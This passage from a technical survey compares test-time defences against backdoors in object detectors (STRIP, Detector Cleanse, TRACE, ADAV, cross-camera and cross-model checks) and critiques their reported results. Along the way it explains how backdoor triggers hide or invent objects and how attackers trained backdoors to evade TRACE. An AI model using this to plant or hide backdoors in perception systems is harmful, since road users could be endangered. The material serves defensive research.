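Testing every box separately also makes false alarms more likely. If each clean box has a 5% chance of falling outside the interval and the boxes are independent, an image with ten clean boxes has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Widening the interval lowers that chance, but more triggers go undetected.

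For disappearance attacks, Detector Cleanse also depends on low-confidence boxes that many systems discard. Chan and colleagues report that the hidden objects still had boxes, with an average confidence below 0.22. If the software returns only boxes above 0.5, there is no box for the hidden pedestrian, so Detector Cleanse cannot compute entropy there.

Zhang and colleagues also object that Detector Cleanse assumes the defender knows the attack, because it judges different attacks by different criteria. Chan and colleagues, however, describe using one interval for all four attack goals, so a defender could run the method without knowing the goal. The expected signs still concern boxes of the attacker's chosen class, and they cover only attacks whose effects the designers knew in advance. A defender facing a new attack would not know whether to expect high entropy, low entropy or no change.

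### Scores on detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on backdoored detectors while evaluating their own defence, TRACE. They used seven attacks: the four from *BadDet*, the untargeted disappearance attack, the blinding version of Detector Collapse, and an attack triggered by a combination of ordinary objects. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the seven attacks.

| Detector and dataset | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | Detector Cleanse |
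|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.554 | 0.457 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.533 | 0.471 | 0.569 | 0.635 |
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 0.551 | 0.475 | 0.552 | 0.649 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.572 | 0.483 | 0.549 | 0.628 |
| YOLOv5, traffic signs | 0.538 | 0.471 | 0.561 | 0.651 |

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo all score near 0.5, the level expected from guessing, although each scored above 0.9 in at least some tests on classifiers. Detector Cleanse did best, with average F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.68, but flagging every image would give about the same F1 if half of the images contained a trigger.

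STRIP's results differed by attack goal, which the averages don't show. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.73 for generation attacks and between 0.45 and 0.55 for disappearance attacks. This difference fits how STRIP works, because generation attacks add a stable false box, while disappearance attacks leave no box to test.

Zhang and colleagues' results for Detector Cleanse are hard to reconcile with those of its designers. The designers reported that it catches 92% of triggered images with 10% false alarms, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.83. Zhang and colleagues measured between 0.54 and 0.65 for the same generation attack. They had no official code, so they rebuilt the method from its description, and they used different combinations of detector and dataset. Either difference could have lowered the scores.

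According to its supplementary material, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* also uses a modified version of STRIP, which blends random noise into the image instead of clean pictures and averages the entropy over all boxes. Noise contains no evidence for another class, so it shifts predictions away from the object's own label less than a clean picture would, and the averaging dilutes the signal from a single false box. The low scores are therefore good evidence against this adaptation of STRIP but weaker evidence against all possible adaptations.

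### Why changing all pixels alike does not work

Zhang and colleagues argue that the classifier methods fail because they change all pixels in the same way, without separating objects from background. Background fills most of a typical detection image, and each object takes up only a small part. When SCALE-UP brightens a street scene, the trigger, the pedestrian and the road all change at once. If the pedestrian's score falls, a tester cannot tell whether the pedestrian became harder to recognise or the detector had been relying on the surroundings.

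The objects in one image also differ in size and contrast. After mild blur, a detector may still find a nearby car but miss a distant cyclist, so even clean images produce a mix of stable and unstable boxes. Stronger blur may erase both the cyclist and a small trigger. The calculation with five views requires a single blur strength that disturbs most clean objects but spares the trigger, and no such strength may exist for a crowded scene.

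Against the attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, SCALE-UP usually rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones (AUROC 0.28 to 0.37). A possible explanation, given in the supplementary material, is that brightening disrupts the trigger, which makes detections less consistent in triggered images than in clean ones. This is plausible because the trigger needs both objects to be recognisable. If brightening left the person recognisable in 70% of copies and the umbrella in 70%, independently of each other, both would be recognisable in only 49%.

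A defender could reverse the rule and flag disagreement, which would raise the AUROC for this attack to between 0.63 and 0.72. But the reversed rule would miss triggers that survive brightening, and the defender does not know in advance which kind of trigger to expect. Using both rules at once, as Detector Cleanse does with its interval, catches both kinds only if clean images reliably score between the two.

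Disappearance attacks are even harder to detect. If the trigger hides the pedestrian in the original image and in every altered copy, the remaining boxes all belong to other objects, such as a parked car, and may vary across the copies exactly as they would for a clean image. No statistic computed from those boxes can then reveal the missing pedestrian. TRACE therefore also places a new object in the image and checks whether the detector can find it.

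## TRACE: changing the background and probing the image

TRACE combines two tests, because a backdoor can create a false object or hide a real one. It looks for false objects by changing the background and measuring how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. It looks for hidden objects by pasting a stop sign at many points in the image and checking where the detector has trouble recognising it. The defender needs only the detector's outputs and some public pictures: backgrounds, one reference picture for each class, and the stop sign.

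For each incoming image, the procedure of Zhang and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Blend 30 backgrounds faintly into the image, one at a time, and run the detector on each blend.
2. Compute the variance of each object's confidence over the 30 blends.
3. Compare each object with the reference picture for its class, and set aside any object that closely resembles it.
4. Take the lowest variance among the remaining objects. This is the contextual variance.
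5. Paste stop signs at random points in the original image, run the detector, and repeat this 50 times with new points.
6. Measure how abruptly the detections change from point to point, and compute the variance of these changes. This is the focal variance.
7. Combine the two variances into one score, and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Why a false object is unusually stable

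Detectors recognise objects partly by their surroundings. For example, about 90% of the balls in COCO are on sports fields, so a detector trained on COCO can learn to associate balls with grass. Zhang and colleagues also describe an image classifier that labelled a bird as a fish because the background was under water.

To test whether triggers depend on their surroundings too, the TRACE researchers cut a dog, a person and a trigger out of photographs and pasted them onto ten backgrounds. The backdoored detectors had learned to report the trigger as a "person". On YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR, confidence in the real dog and person varied widely with the background, while confidence in the trigger stayed high.

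Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the backdoor gets into the model. The trigger looks nearly the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label, so the detector learns a direct link between the two. They add in the supplementary material that the trigger appears in many different scenes across the poisoned images. No particular background therefore helps predict the attacker's label, so the detector learns to ignore the background.

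Cutting out every object in every incoming image would take too much computing. TRACE therefore blends each background $\delta$ into the whole image $x$:

$$x_\delta=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\delta$$

In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues used 50 backgrounds with $\alpha=0.15$, so each blend was 85% original image and 15% background. On YOLO, the trigger's confidence had a variance of only 0.008 (a standard deviation of about 0.09). Confidence for cars, surfboards and people varied much more, both on YOLO and on the other two detectors.

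Blending also changes the objects' pixels, so it isolates the effect of context less cleanly than the cut-out test. Some of the variation in the detector's confidence in a car may come from lower contrast or from background shapes that show through the car. A low $\alpha$ reduces this interference but does not remove it. For detecting triggers, the cause of the variation matters less than whether confidence varies more for real objects than for false ones.

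Changing the background can raise or lower a detector's confidence. Zhang and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image behind each detection, and found that the detector had recognised a banana largely by the green plants around it. Blending in a picture of a fire lowered the detector's confidence in the banana. A new background raised its confidence in a bird, which it had first recognised by the bird's own features.

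Zhang and colleagues first define the stability of an object $o$ as the largest difference between its confidence on any two backgrounds:

$$\Delta_B(o)=\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\left|F(o\oplus\delta_1)_y-F(o\oplus\delta_2)_y\right|$$

Here $F(o\oplus\delta)_y$ is the detector's confidence that $o$ belongs to its reported class $y$ when the background is $\delta$. But one failed detection can determine this number. If an object has a confidence of 0.9 on 29 backgrounds and the detector misses it on the thirtieth, the largest difference is 0.9, although the object was almost perfectly stable. The variance in that case is only 0.026. TRACE therefore uses the variance over all $b$ backgrounds:

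$$V_B(o)=\mathrm{Var}\left\{F(o\oplus\delta_1)_y,\ldots,F(o\oplus\delta_b)_y\right\}$$

### Signs that are stable without a backdoor

Some ordinary objects are as stable as triggers. Stop signs all have the same shape, colours and lettering, so a clean detector can recognise them without relying on the background. Zhang and colleagues call such objects "natural backdoor objects", although no one has tampered with the training. Without a correction, TRACE would find a suspiciously stable object in almost every picture of a stop sign.

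The correction relies on the fact that two photographs of stop signs look much more alike than two photographs of dogs. TRACE compares each detected object with one reference picture of its reported class, which the defender can take from the internet. COCO has 80 classes and so needs 80 pictures. The comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how closely two images $a$ and $r$ match in brightness, contrast and pattern:

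$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,r)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_r+c_1)(2s_{ar}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_r^2+c_1)(s_a^2+s_r^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are mean brightnesses, $s_a^2$ and $s_r^2$ are variances, $s_{ar}$ is the covariance of the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. TRACE ignores every object that scores above a threshold $\tau$ and keeps the lowest variance among the rest:

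$$V_B(x)=\min_{i:\;\mathrm{SSIM}(o_i,\,r_{y_i})\le\tau}V_B(o_i)$$

Here $r_{y_i}$ is the reference picture for the class that the detector reports for object $i$. Zhang and colleagues chose $\tau=0.1$.

In the street scene, the car, pedestrian and stop sign might have variances of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.006 (invented values). TRACE ignores the stop sign because it resembles the reference, so the contextual variance is 0.06. If a sticker on the stop sign makes the detector report a "person" there with a variance of 0.008, TRACE compares this object with the reference picture of a person. That picture looks nothing like a stop sign, so the object stays in the calculation and lowers the contextual variance to 0.008. Without the filter, the clean scene would have scored 0.006 and looked more suspicious than the triggered one.

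SSIM cannot detect triggers by itself. According to the supplementary material, most ordinary objects match their reference pictures as poorly as triggers do, and only the naturally stable objects match well. A tilted or half-hidden stop sign might match its reference too poorly for TRACE to ignore it, which could cause a false alarm. The first test would also miss a trigger that happened to resemble the reference picture for the attacker's label.

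The contextual variance is also undefined when no object remains after filtering, for example because the road is empty or a backdoor has hidden every object. An implementation needs a default value for this case, and only the second test can distinguish an empty road from hidden objects.

### Finding hidden objects with a stop sign

Stop signs are a problem in the first test but useful in the second, because the detector recognised them with high confidence almost everywhere in an image. Other objects were less stable. When Zhang and colleagues slid a picture of a car across an image, the detector's confidence in it depended heavily on its position, and a surfboard became undetectable after a slight shift. A drop in confidence for such objects could simply mean that they were in an unusual place. For a stop sign, a sharp drop is more likely to come from something in the image.

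They then slid the stop sign across the same image again, this time with a disappearance trigger in the centre. Confidence was high when the sign was near the edges and dropped sharply when it was close to the trigger, but recovered when the sign covered the trigger completely. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Island Effect" because the recovery looks like an island surrounded by water when confidence is mapped.

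The drop occurs because a disappearance backdoor makes the detector treat the area around the trigger as background. The first stage of Faster R-CNN has about 17,100 candidate boxes, and neighbouring boxes draw on much of the same image information. The trigger therefore affects candidates for the stop sign as well as those for the object the attacker wants to hide. The recovery occurs when the sign covers the trigger, because the detector no longer receives the pattern that activates the backdoor.

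To express this as a formula, let $x^p$ be the image with the stop sign pasted at point $p$, and let $c(p)$ be the detector's confidence in the sign there. The abruptness of the changes at $p$ is

$$g(p)=\left|\nabla^2c(p)\right|+\left\|\left[F(x^{p+\Delta p})-F(x^p)\right]_+\right\|_1$$

The first term uses the Laplacian, $\nabla^2$, which measures how far the confidence at a point differs from the average around it. For equally spaced points on a line, it corresponds to the sum of the two neighbouring values minus twice the middle one. Suppose the confidence runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, with the trigger under the middle point. The results for the five interior points are −0.7, 1.4, −1.4, 1.4 and −0.7. On a clean image with a constant confidence of 0.9, they are all zero. They are also zero if the confidence declines steadily, as from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, so a steady change does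 not count as suspicious.

The second term covers the other detections. The brackets with the plus sign keep only increases, so the term grows when a new object appears as the stop sign moves. This matters for a backdoor that hides only people, because such a backdoor may hardly affect a stop sign. When the sign covers a sticker on a hidden pedestrian, the pedestrian should reappear in the output, unless the sign also covers too much of the pedestrian.

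Taken literally, the second term would also count a pedestrian who reappears because the sign has moved out of the way. Zhang and colleagues describe it as counting only detections absent from the original image's output, which avoids this problem.

They define the focal measure for an image as the integral of $g(p)$ over all positions, then use a variance in the final score. An integral is a single number and has no variance, so the score makes sense only if TRACE evaluates $g$ separately at each sampled point:

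$$V_F(x)=\mathrm{Var}\left\{g(p_1),\ldots,g(p_{fk})\right\}$$

Sliding the sign across every pixel would take far too many runs, so TRACE makes $f$ copies of the image and pastes $k$ non-overlapping signs into each. In an example from the supplementary material, the signs covered nearly every position after 30 copies. In the example with the line of points, adding 15 points where $g$ is zero gives a variance of 0.26, compared with 0 for the clean image.

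### One score from two variances

A low contextual variance and a high focal variance are both suspicious, so TRACE subtracts one from the other after passing each through the sigmoid function:

$$\mathrm{Trace}(x)=\sigma\left(V_F(x)\right)-\sigma\left(V_B(x)\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

TRACE flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The next table shows four cases, all with invented variances.

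| Image | Focal variance | Contextual variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, with a hidden object and a false one | 0.3 | 0.008 | +0.07 |
| Triggered, with only a false object | 0.02 | 0.008 | +0.003 |
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Clean, with a more cluttered scene | 0.07 | 0.06 | +0.002 |

With $\gamma=0$, TRACE flags an image whenever the focal variance exceeds the contextual variance, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. This rule flags all three images with positive scores, including the clean cluttered one.

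The two tests have unequal weight. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and $\sigma(V_B)$ can only range from 0.5 to 0.562. The focal variance can be larger, since the changes it is based on can exceed 1. For small values, the sigmoid is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter, so it does little to balance the two. A moderate disturbance in the stop-sign test can therefore outweigh the stability of a false object, as the cluttered scene shows.

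### Results on 42 backdoored detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on the same seven attacks as the competing methods. For the attack triggered by a combination of ordinary objects, they used the version that makes objects disappear. They report 42 backdoored models in their results and 63 in their conclusion. Three detectors, three datasets and seven attacks would give 63, but the published results cover only six of the nine combinations of detector and dataset, so the evidence comes from 42 models. The supplementary material has no results for the other three combinations, which are Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and both Faster R-CNN and DETR on traffic signs.

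The table gives averages over the seven attacks, and in the last column the AUROC for the combination trigger alone.

| Detector and dataset | F1 | AUROC | AUROC, combination trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.817 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.750 |
| DETR, COCO | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.756 |
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.767 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.767 |
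| YOLOv5, traffic signs | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.853 |

TRACE's mean AUROC over the six rows is 0.87, compared with 0.64 for Detector Cleanse, the best of the older methods. Zhang and colleagues claim a 30% improvement in AUROC, which is a relative figure. They also summarise TRACE's stability with a mean AUROC of 0.897, but that is close to the results for YOLOv5 alone and well above those for DETR.

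TRACE did best with YOLOv5 on every dataset, possibly because Zhang and colleagues developed much of the method on YOLO, including the sliding experiments with the car and the stop sign. The difference was large for generation attacks, which the background test should catch. On COCO, the AUROC was 0.91 with YOLOv5, 0.83 with DETR and 0.77 with Faster R-CNN. The blinding attack, which hides everything in view, was much easier to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.94 on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

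An AUROC of 0.90 is much better than guessing but may be too low for a camera that processes many clean frames. If the scores of clean and triggered images followed normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only about 30% of the triggered images, and one with 5% false alarms would catch about 57%.

The combination trigger was the hardest to detect. Its two objects are ordinary parts of the scene, so neither needs to be unusually stable, and there is no separate pattern for the stop sign to cover. The results are still better than chance, perhaps because the sign sometimes covers one of the two objects, which would break the combination and make the object hidden by the backdoor reappear.

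Nobody has yet reported how well TRACE works against the stricter version of this trigger, in which the umbrella must be above the person. Zhao and colleagues instead tested Detector Cleanse, which flagged 5 of 30 triggered images when the detector mislabeled the person and 1 of 30 when it failed to detect the person. *BadDet+* also did not test TRACE.

Zhang and colleagues probably made TRACE's task easier by testing it only on backdoors that succeeded in more than 90% of cases, on the grounds that detecting a failed attack is meaningless. This threshold reasonably excludes attacks that hardly work, but it also excludes backdoors that would be dangerous, such as most of those tested on photographed road signs. Less reliable triggers may also produce less stable false boxes and a weaker island.

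Second, the disappearance attack from *BadDet* put a trigger on every object of the chosen class. A test image with five pedestrians could therefore contain five triggers, each able to disturb the stop sign. A street scene with one person in a trigger T-shirt would give TRACE only one trigger to find.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed the background test, the stop-sign test and the similarity filter from TRACE one at a time, and each removal made it less accurate. They ran these ablations on regional and global misclassification attacks, which remove a correct detection and add a false one, so the background test and the stop-sign test each had something to detect. The results do not show whether both tests help when an attack only creates objects or only hides them. In those cases, the test that does not apply may add more noise than information.

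Using more backgrounds and more copies with stop signs improved accuracy but took longer. Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 backgrounds and 50 copies, so the detector runs about 80 times for each image.

TRACE's main F1 scores use a threshold chosen from experience. A defender who has no basis for choosing one can set it to zero. With that setting, TRACE's average F1 was still higher than Detector Cleanse's at its best threshold.

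### Attackers who know about TRACE

Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE, assuming an attacker who fully knows the method. They did this for three of the *BadDet* attacks and varied how much weight the training gave to evasion. Each cell gives TRACE's AUROC, followed by the attack success rate in percent.

| Attack | Least evasion | Some evasion | More evasion | Most evasion |
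|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.942 / 97.5 | 0.879 / 94.4 | 0.747 / 84.3 | 0.620 / 73.3 |
| Disappearance | 0.851 / 89.3 | 0.794 / 84.1 | 0.576 / 75.2 | 0.594 / 58.3 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.929 / 94.7 | 0.886 / 93.3 | 0.702 / 81.0 | 0.614 / 68.1 |

They conclude that TRACE resists such attackers, because evading it makes the attack much less successful. They attribute this to conflicting aims, since the attacker needs the detector to respond strongly to the trigger, but the trigger has to behave like an ordinary object to evade TRACE. They also observed that the behaviour TRACE measures became more abnormal as an ordinary backdoor grew stronger during training.

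The results do not support the claim of resistance for disappearance attacks, although the conflict is real. In the third column, TRACE's AUROC is 0.58, close to guessing, while the attack still hides its target in 75% of cases. The F1 score is 0.61, below the 0.67 for simply flagging every image. The attacker gave up 14 percentage points of success compared with the least evasive version, but may well find an attack that TRACE can hardly detect more useful than one that works nine times out of ten and is detected.

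Putting even more emphasis on evasion lowered the disappearance attack's success rate to 58% and made the attack slightly easier for TRACE to detect. The trade-off between evasion and success was steadier for generation and misclassification. At the highest level of evasion, TRACE's AUROC was about 0.62 for both, and the attacks still succeeded in 73% and 68% of cases, respectively.

These tests cover one way of evading TRACE, and another might have fewer drawbacks for the attacker. The results are therefore a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

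## Comparing video frames, cameras and parts of the system

TRACE creates its own views by altering one frame about 80 times, but many systems already produce other outputs that a defender could compare. The camera records another frame a fraction of a second later, a second camera may cover the same street, and a car may carry a laser scanner or run a second model on the same image. Such a comparison can expose a backdoor only if the trigger affects the two outputs differently.

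Most of the evidence for these methods comes from adversarial patches and other attacks on normally trained models. Module inconsistency analysis, which compares two stages of a single detector, is the only method below that researchers have tested on backdoored detectors.

### Following objects from frame to frame

A pedestrian cannot vanish in the middle of an empty road, and a stop sign cannot turn into a speed-limit sign. A temporal check looks for such impossible changes:

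1. Predict where each known object should appear in the next frame.
2. Run the detector on that frame and match its boxes to the predictions, usually by IoU.
3. If an object has no match, look for a physical reason. It may have left the image, passed behind a lorry or become too small to detect.
4. Flag the object if there is no such reason, or if its box now has a different label.

Driving systems usually perform the first two steps anyway, because they need to know how the objects around the car are moving. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the common design. A Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts its next position, and then corrects the prediction with the detector's new box. For one coordinate, the correction is a weighted average:

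$$\hat{x}=x_p+\frac{u}{u+v}\,(x_d-x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the predicted position, $x_d$ is the detected one, and $u$ and $v$ are their variances. If the prediction is 100 pixels with a variance of 4 and the detection is 106 with a variance of 8, the new estimate is 102. When the detector returns no box, the filter uses the prediction alone.

Trackers tolerate short gaps because detectors sometimes miss real objects. In a typical configuration for 30 frames per second, the tracker starts following an object after six detections in a row and drops it after 60 frames without a match. To erase a tracked object, an attack therefore has to succeed in every frame for two seconds. If it works in 98% of frames, independently of one another, its chance of succeeding throughout any given two seconds is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. On the same assumption, an attacker who can wait would get 60 misses in a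 row after about 4 seconds on average, or after about three minutes if the success rate were 90%.

In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) compare the detector's output for each frame with its output for a copy of the frame that has fewer brightness levels. The check raises an alarm only if the two outputs keep disagreeing for longer than the tracker can tolerate. They reason that a shorter attack would not affect the car's driving.

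However, Jia and colleagues had already found a short attack that fools the tracker. It removes an object's box and adds a false one slightly to the side, so the tracker follows the false box and calculates a wrong velocity. On 20 driving clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks not designed to fool the tracker. The tracker may then report the misplaced object for up to two seconds, so an alarm that waits for 60 frames comes too late. A backdoor that shifts boxes might have the same effect, but these tests used an adversarial attack, not a backdoor.

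### ADAV's two stages

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defense designed for adversarial patches that make most or all of the objects in a driving scene disappear. ADAV compares the detector's whole output instead of tracking individual objects.

The first stage runs on every frame and computes the mean squared difference between YOLOv5's raw output for the current frame and its output half a second earlier. This difference averaged 46.9 when a patch had entered the scene in between and 25.5 when none had. Clean frames differ too, because the car and everything around it have moved.

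The second stage runs only if the difference exceeds a threshold. It calculates which pixels contributed most to the change, covers the regions that stand out with a neutral colour and runs the detector again. Because ADAV skips this stage on most clean frames, it processed clean video at 56 frames per second, compared with 63 for the detector alone. It processed attacked video at 20 frames per second. The defence raised mAP on attacked video from 0.22 to 0.36 and lowered it on clean video from 0.46 to 0.44.

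ADAV flagged 95% of the frames with large patches but only 52% of those with small ones. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked frames, the reported precision implies that ADAV also flagged about a fifth of the clean ones. Mu accepts these false alarms because the second stage may find nothing suspicious to cover in those frames. The test used 100 dashcam clips and copies of them with a pasted-in patch that moved and changed size, so it does not show how ADAV would perform on a printed patch in front of a real camera.

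ADAV could be of limited use against backdoors because it measures the change in all 25,200 of YOLOv5's candidate boxes together. A patch that hides every object in the scene changes many of these boxes, but a backdoor that hides one pedestrian may change so few that the effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

Second, ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, or that another method has cleaned it. After that, it stores the output of every frame it accepts or repairs as the reference for a later frame. If it misses a triggered frame, the wrong output becomes a reference. ADAV could miss a trigger that approaches slowly, since the trigger would look small at first.

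### Triggers that are there from the start

A trigger that takes effect mid-scene, like the lamp-lit ink in *FIGhost*, creates one inconsistency between frames for a temporal check to detect. If the check misses it, the tracker drops the object after two seconds, and later frames are consistent with one another.

A trigger T-shirt worn from the first frame causes no break. The detector may still find the wearer in an occasional frame, but the tracker needs six detections in a row and discards isolated ones as noise, which helps the attacker. Turning round could still expose the wearer, because the shirt works only from the front. A temporal check would record a person who vanishes when they turn towards the camera.

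*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check for spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals to a laser scanner. The check compares detected objects with those expected from earlier motion. This paper, too, leaves attacks that continue over many frames to future work.

*FlyTrap* (2025) provides some evidence from physical attacks. It tested several consistency checks on videos of an attack on camera-based target tracking. The checks raised few false alarms on ordinary videos and often detected the basic attack. But the videos involved tracking a single object, which is easier than handling a busy driving scene, and the attack was adversarial rather than a backdoor.

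*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* advises comparing video frames, but no published study appears to have tested this on a backdoored detector. The T-shirt videos would suit such a test because in some of them the picture on the shirt comes into view partway through.

### Overlapping cameras

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares images both over time and between cameras. Its detection model takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, a twentieth of a second apart. A small convolutional network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block then relates the three cameras, and a second relates the two moments. The model classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digitally added patterns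 that produce ghost objects.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the samples came from one route in a driving simulator, and the model had trained on the same three attacks. An older detection method, originally for image classification, reached 98.1%, so comparing cameras and moments can explain only a small part of the result. When Sahu and colleagues looked for attacked images without training on the attacks, only the blur attack stood out from normal images, and only partly. They did not test AD² against an attacker who knows about it.

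The three attacks also distort the images, whereas a person wearing a trigger T-shirt does not, and all three cameras record the same ordinary shirt. AD² would have no basis for flagging the shirt, because the error is in the detector's bounding boxes, which AD² does not examine.

A defender could instead compare the boxes from different cameras. If the cameras feed the same detector, the backdoor is the same for every view, so the outputs can disagree only when the cameras record different things. The T-shirt is a favourable case, because the detector would usually find the wearer in the view from behind even when it misses them in the view from the front. But neighbouring cameras on a car view the scene from almost the same direction, and an umbrella overhead works as a trigger from every side. If the software first merges the pictures into one 3D model, as in *GHOSTSPLAT*, the same false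 object can appear even in views from opposite sides.

### A detector and a segmentation model

Two models can also examine the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object. Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's objects that match and the share of the segmentation model's objects that match. With $n$ matched pairs and $N_{det}$ and $N_{seg}$ objects in total, this simplifies to

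$$C=\frac{2n}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

The defence flags an image when $C$ is too low. Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images with small adversarial changes to the pixels. Every pair had an AUROC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. For one pair, the average score fell from 0.91 on clean images to 0.10 when the attack targeted the detector.

A backdoor that hides a single person would lower the score much less. Suppose a scene contains ten objects and the detector misses only the person with the trigger. Nine objects match, so $C=18/19$, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If the person is the only object in view, $C$ falls to 0. A defender could flag every unmatched person instead, but this would cause more false alarms because the two models sometimes disagree about clean images too.

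The best pairs in these tests had similar designs and the same type of backbone, the part of a model that extracts visual features. An adversarial change made for one model often disrupted the other, but the two then detected different false objects, which produced a low score. This result may not apply to backdoors, because an attacker can train two models to make the same mistake.

The two models may share a backdoor even if nobody planned it. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a classifier built on a backdoored pretrained encoder inherits the backdoor, even after fine-tuning. A detector and a segmentation model built on the same downloaded backbone could also inherit one. Using different backbones does not help if both models learn from the same poisoned images, because these images can plant one backdoor in several detectors, as in *TransCAB*. A defender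 therefore needs models with different training data and different pretrained parts, which is harder to verify than a difference in design.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to make both outputs wrong but consistent. The average score rose to 0.52, and the AUROC was still 0.95. This attacker could change only the pixels. The tests do not cover an attacker who supplies both models and could train them to agree whenever the trigger is present.

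In a physical test, a car approached a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector failed to recognise the sign but the segmentation model still found it, and the check logged an alert. The researchers had computed the alteration to fool only the detector, so the two models did not share the weakness.

### Two stages of one detector

Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, look for disagreement between the two stages of a single detector. If a backdoor affects only the second stage, the first may still propose the region around a pedestrian that the second classifies as background.

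Their method, module inconsistency analysis, computes the difference between the two stages' classification scores for each proposed region. It ignores very small differences and averages the rest. An average above 0.58 suggests a backdoor. Zhang and Liang tested four versions of Faster R-CNN on COCO, with a small white patch digitally stamped on each object to make it disappear:

| Detector | Average without backdoor | Average with backdoor |
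|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold separates the two columns, but the gap is narrow. The highest average without a backdoor is 0.55 and the lowest with one is 0.61. Zhang and Liang trained each version five times but give only the averages, so it is unclear whether every model fell on the correct side of the threshold. The method also takes images with the trigger as input, which someone inspecting an unknown model would not normally have. It might work as a test-time check, since the disagreement was strongest around the trigger, but Zhang and Liang did not measure how often it would flag clean images.

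They also tried to remove the backdoor by resetting the affected stage and fine-tuning the detector on clean images. For Faster R-CNN, average precision rose from 0.088 to 0.285 on triggered images but fell from 0.337 to 0.285 on clean ones. The repaired detectors score the same on clean and triggered images, to three decimals, on all six measures. This is surprising, because even a harmless patch should change a few detections.

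Wang and colleagues later tested the method on backdoors that affect the whole scene. They used 18 backdoored and 18 clean Faster R-CNN models for each attack and dataset, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding with false boxes | PASCAL VOC | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Flooding with false boxes | COCO | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
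| Hiding all objects | PASCAL VOC | 77.8% | 0% | 88.9% |
| Hiding all objects | COCO | 55.6% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Relabelling all objects | PASCAL VOC | 88.9% | 16.7% | 86.1% |
| Relabelling all objects | COCO | 83.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to backdoors that corrupt several parts of the detector at once, which removes the disagreement the method relies on. The T-shirt attack on Faster R-CNN probably has a similar effect, because it had to affect the first stage as well, and the two stages' scores agree if both treat the wearer as background.

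Among the sources compared here, the two stages are the least independent because they belong to one model, use the same extracted features and usually learn from the same images. The method cannot run on one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

### A second kind of sensor

A radar or a laser scanner does not depend on colours or printed patterns. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, describes a simple presence check for cameras that watch for hostile boats. It raises an alarm if the radar tracks an object that the camera system does not report. Such a check needs no earlier frame, so in principle it could also reveal a person who has worn a trigger shirt from the start, if the second sensor can detect people.

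Checking whether the camera and radar both detect an object does not reveal a false label, because both still report an object. An earlier method, PercepGuard, checks whether an object moves as its label would suggest, but it measures the motion from the camera's own bounding boxes. Reifschneider argues that an attack on the camera could therefore falsify both the label and the motion, and measures the motion with radar instead.

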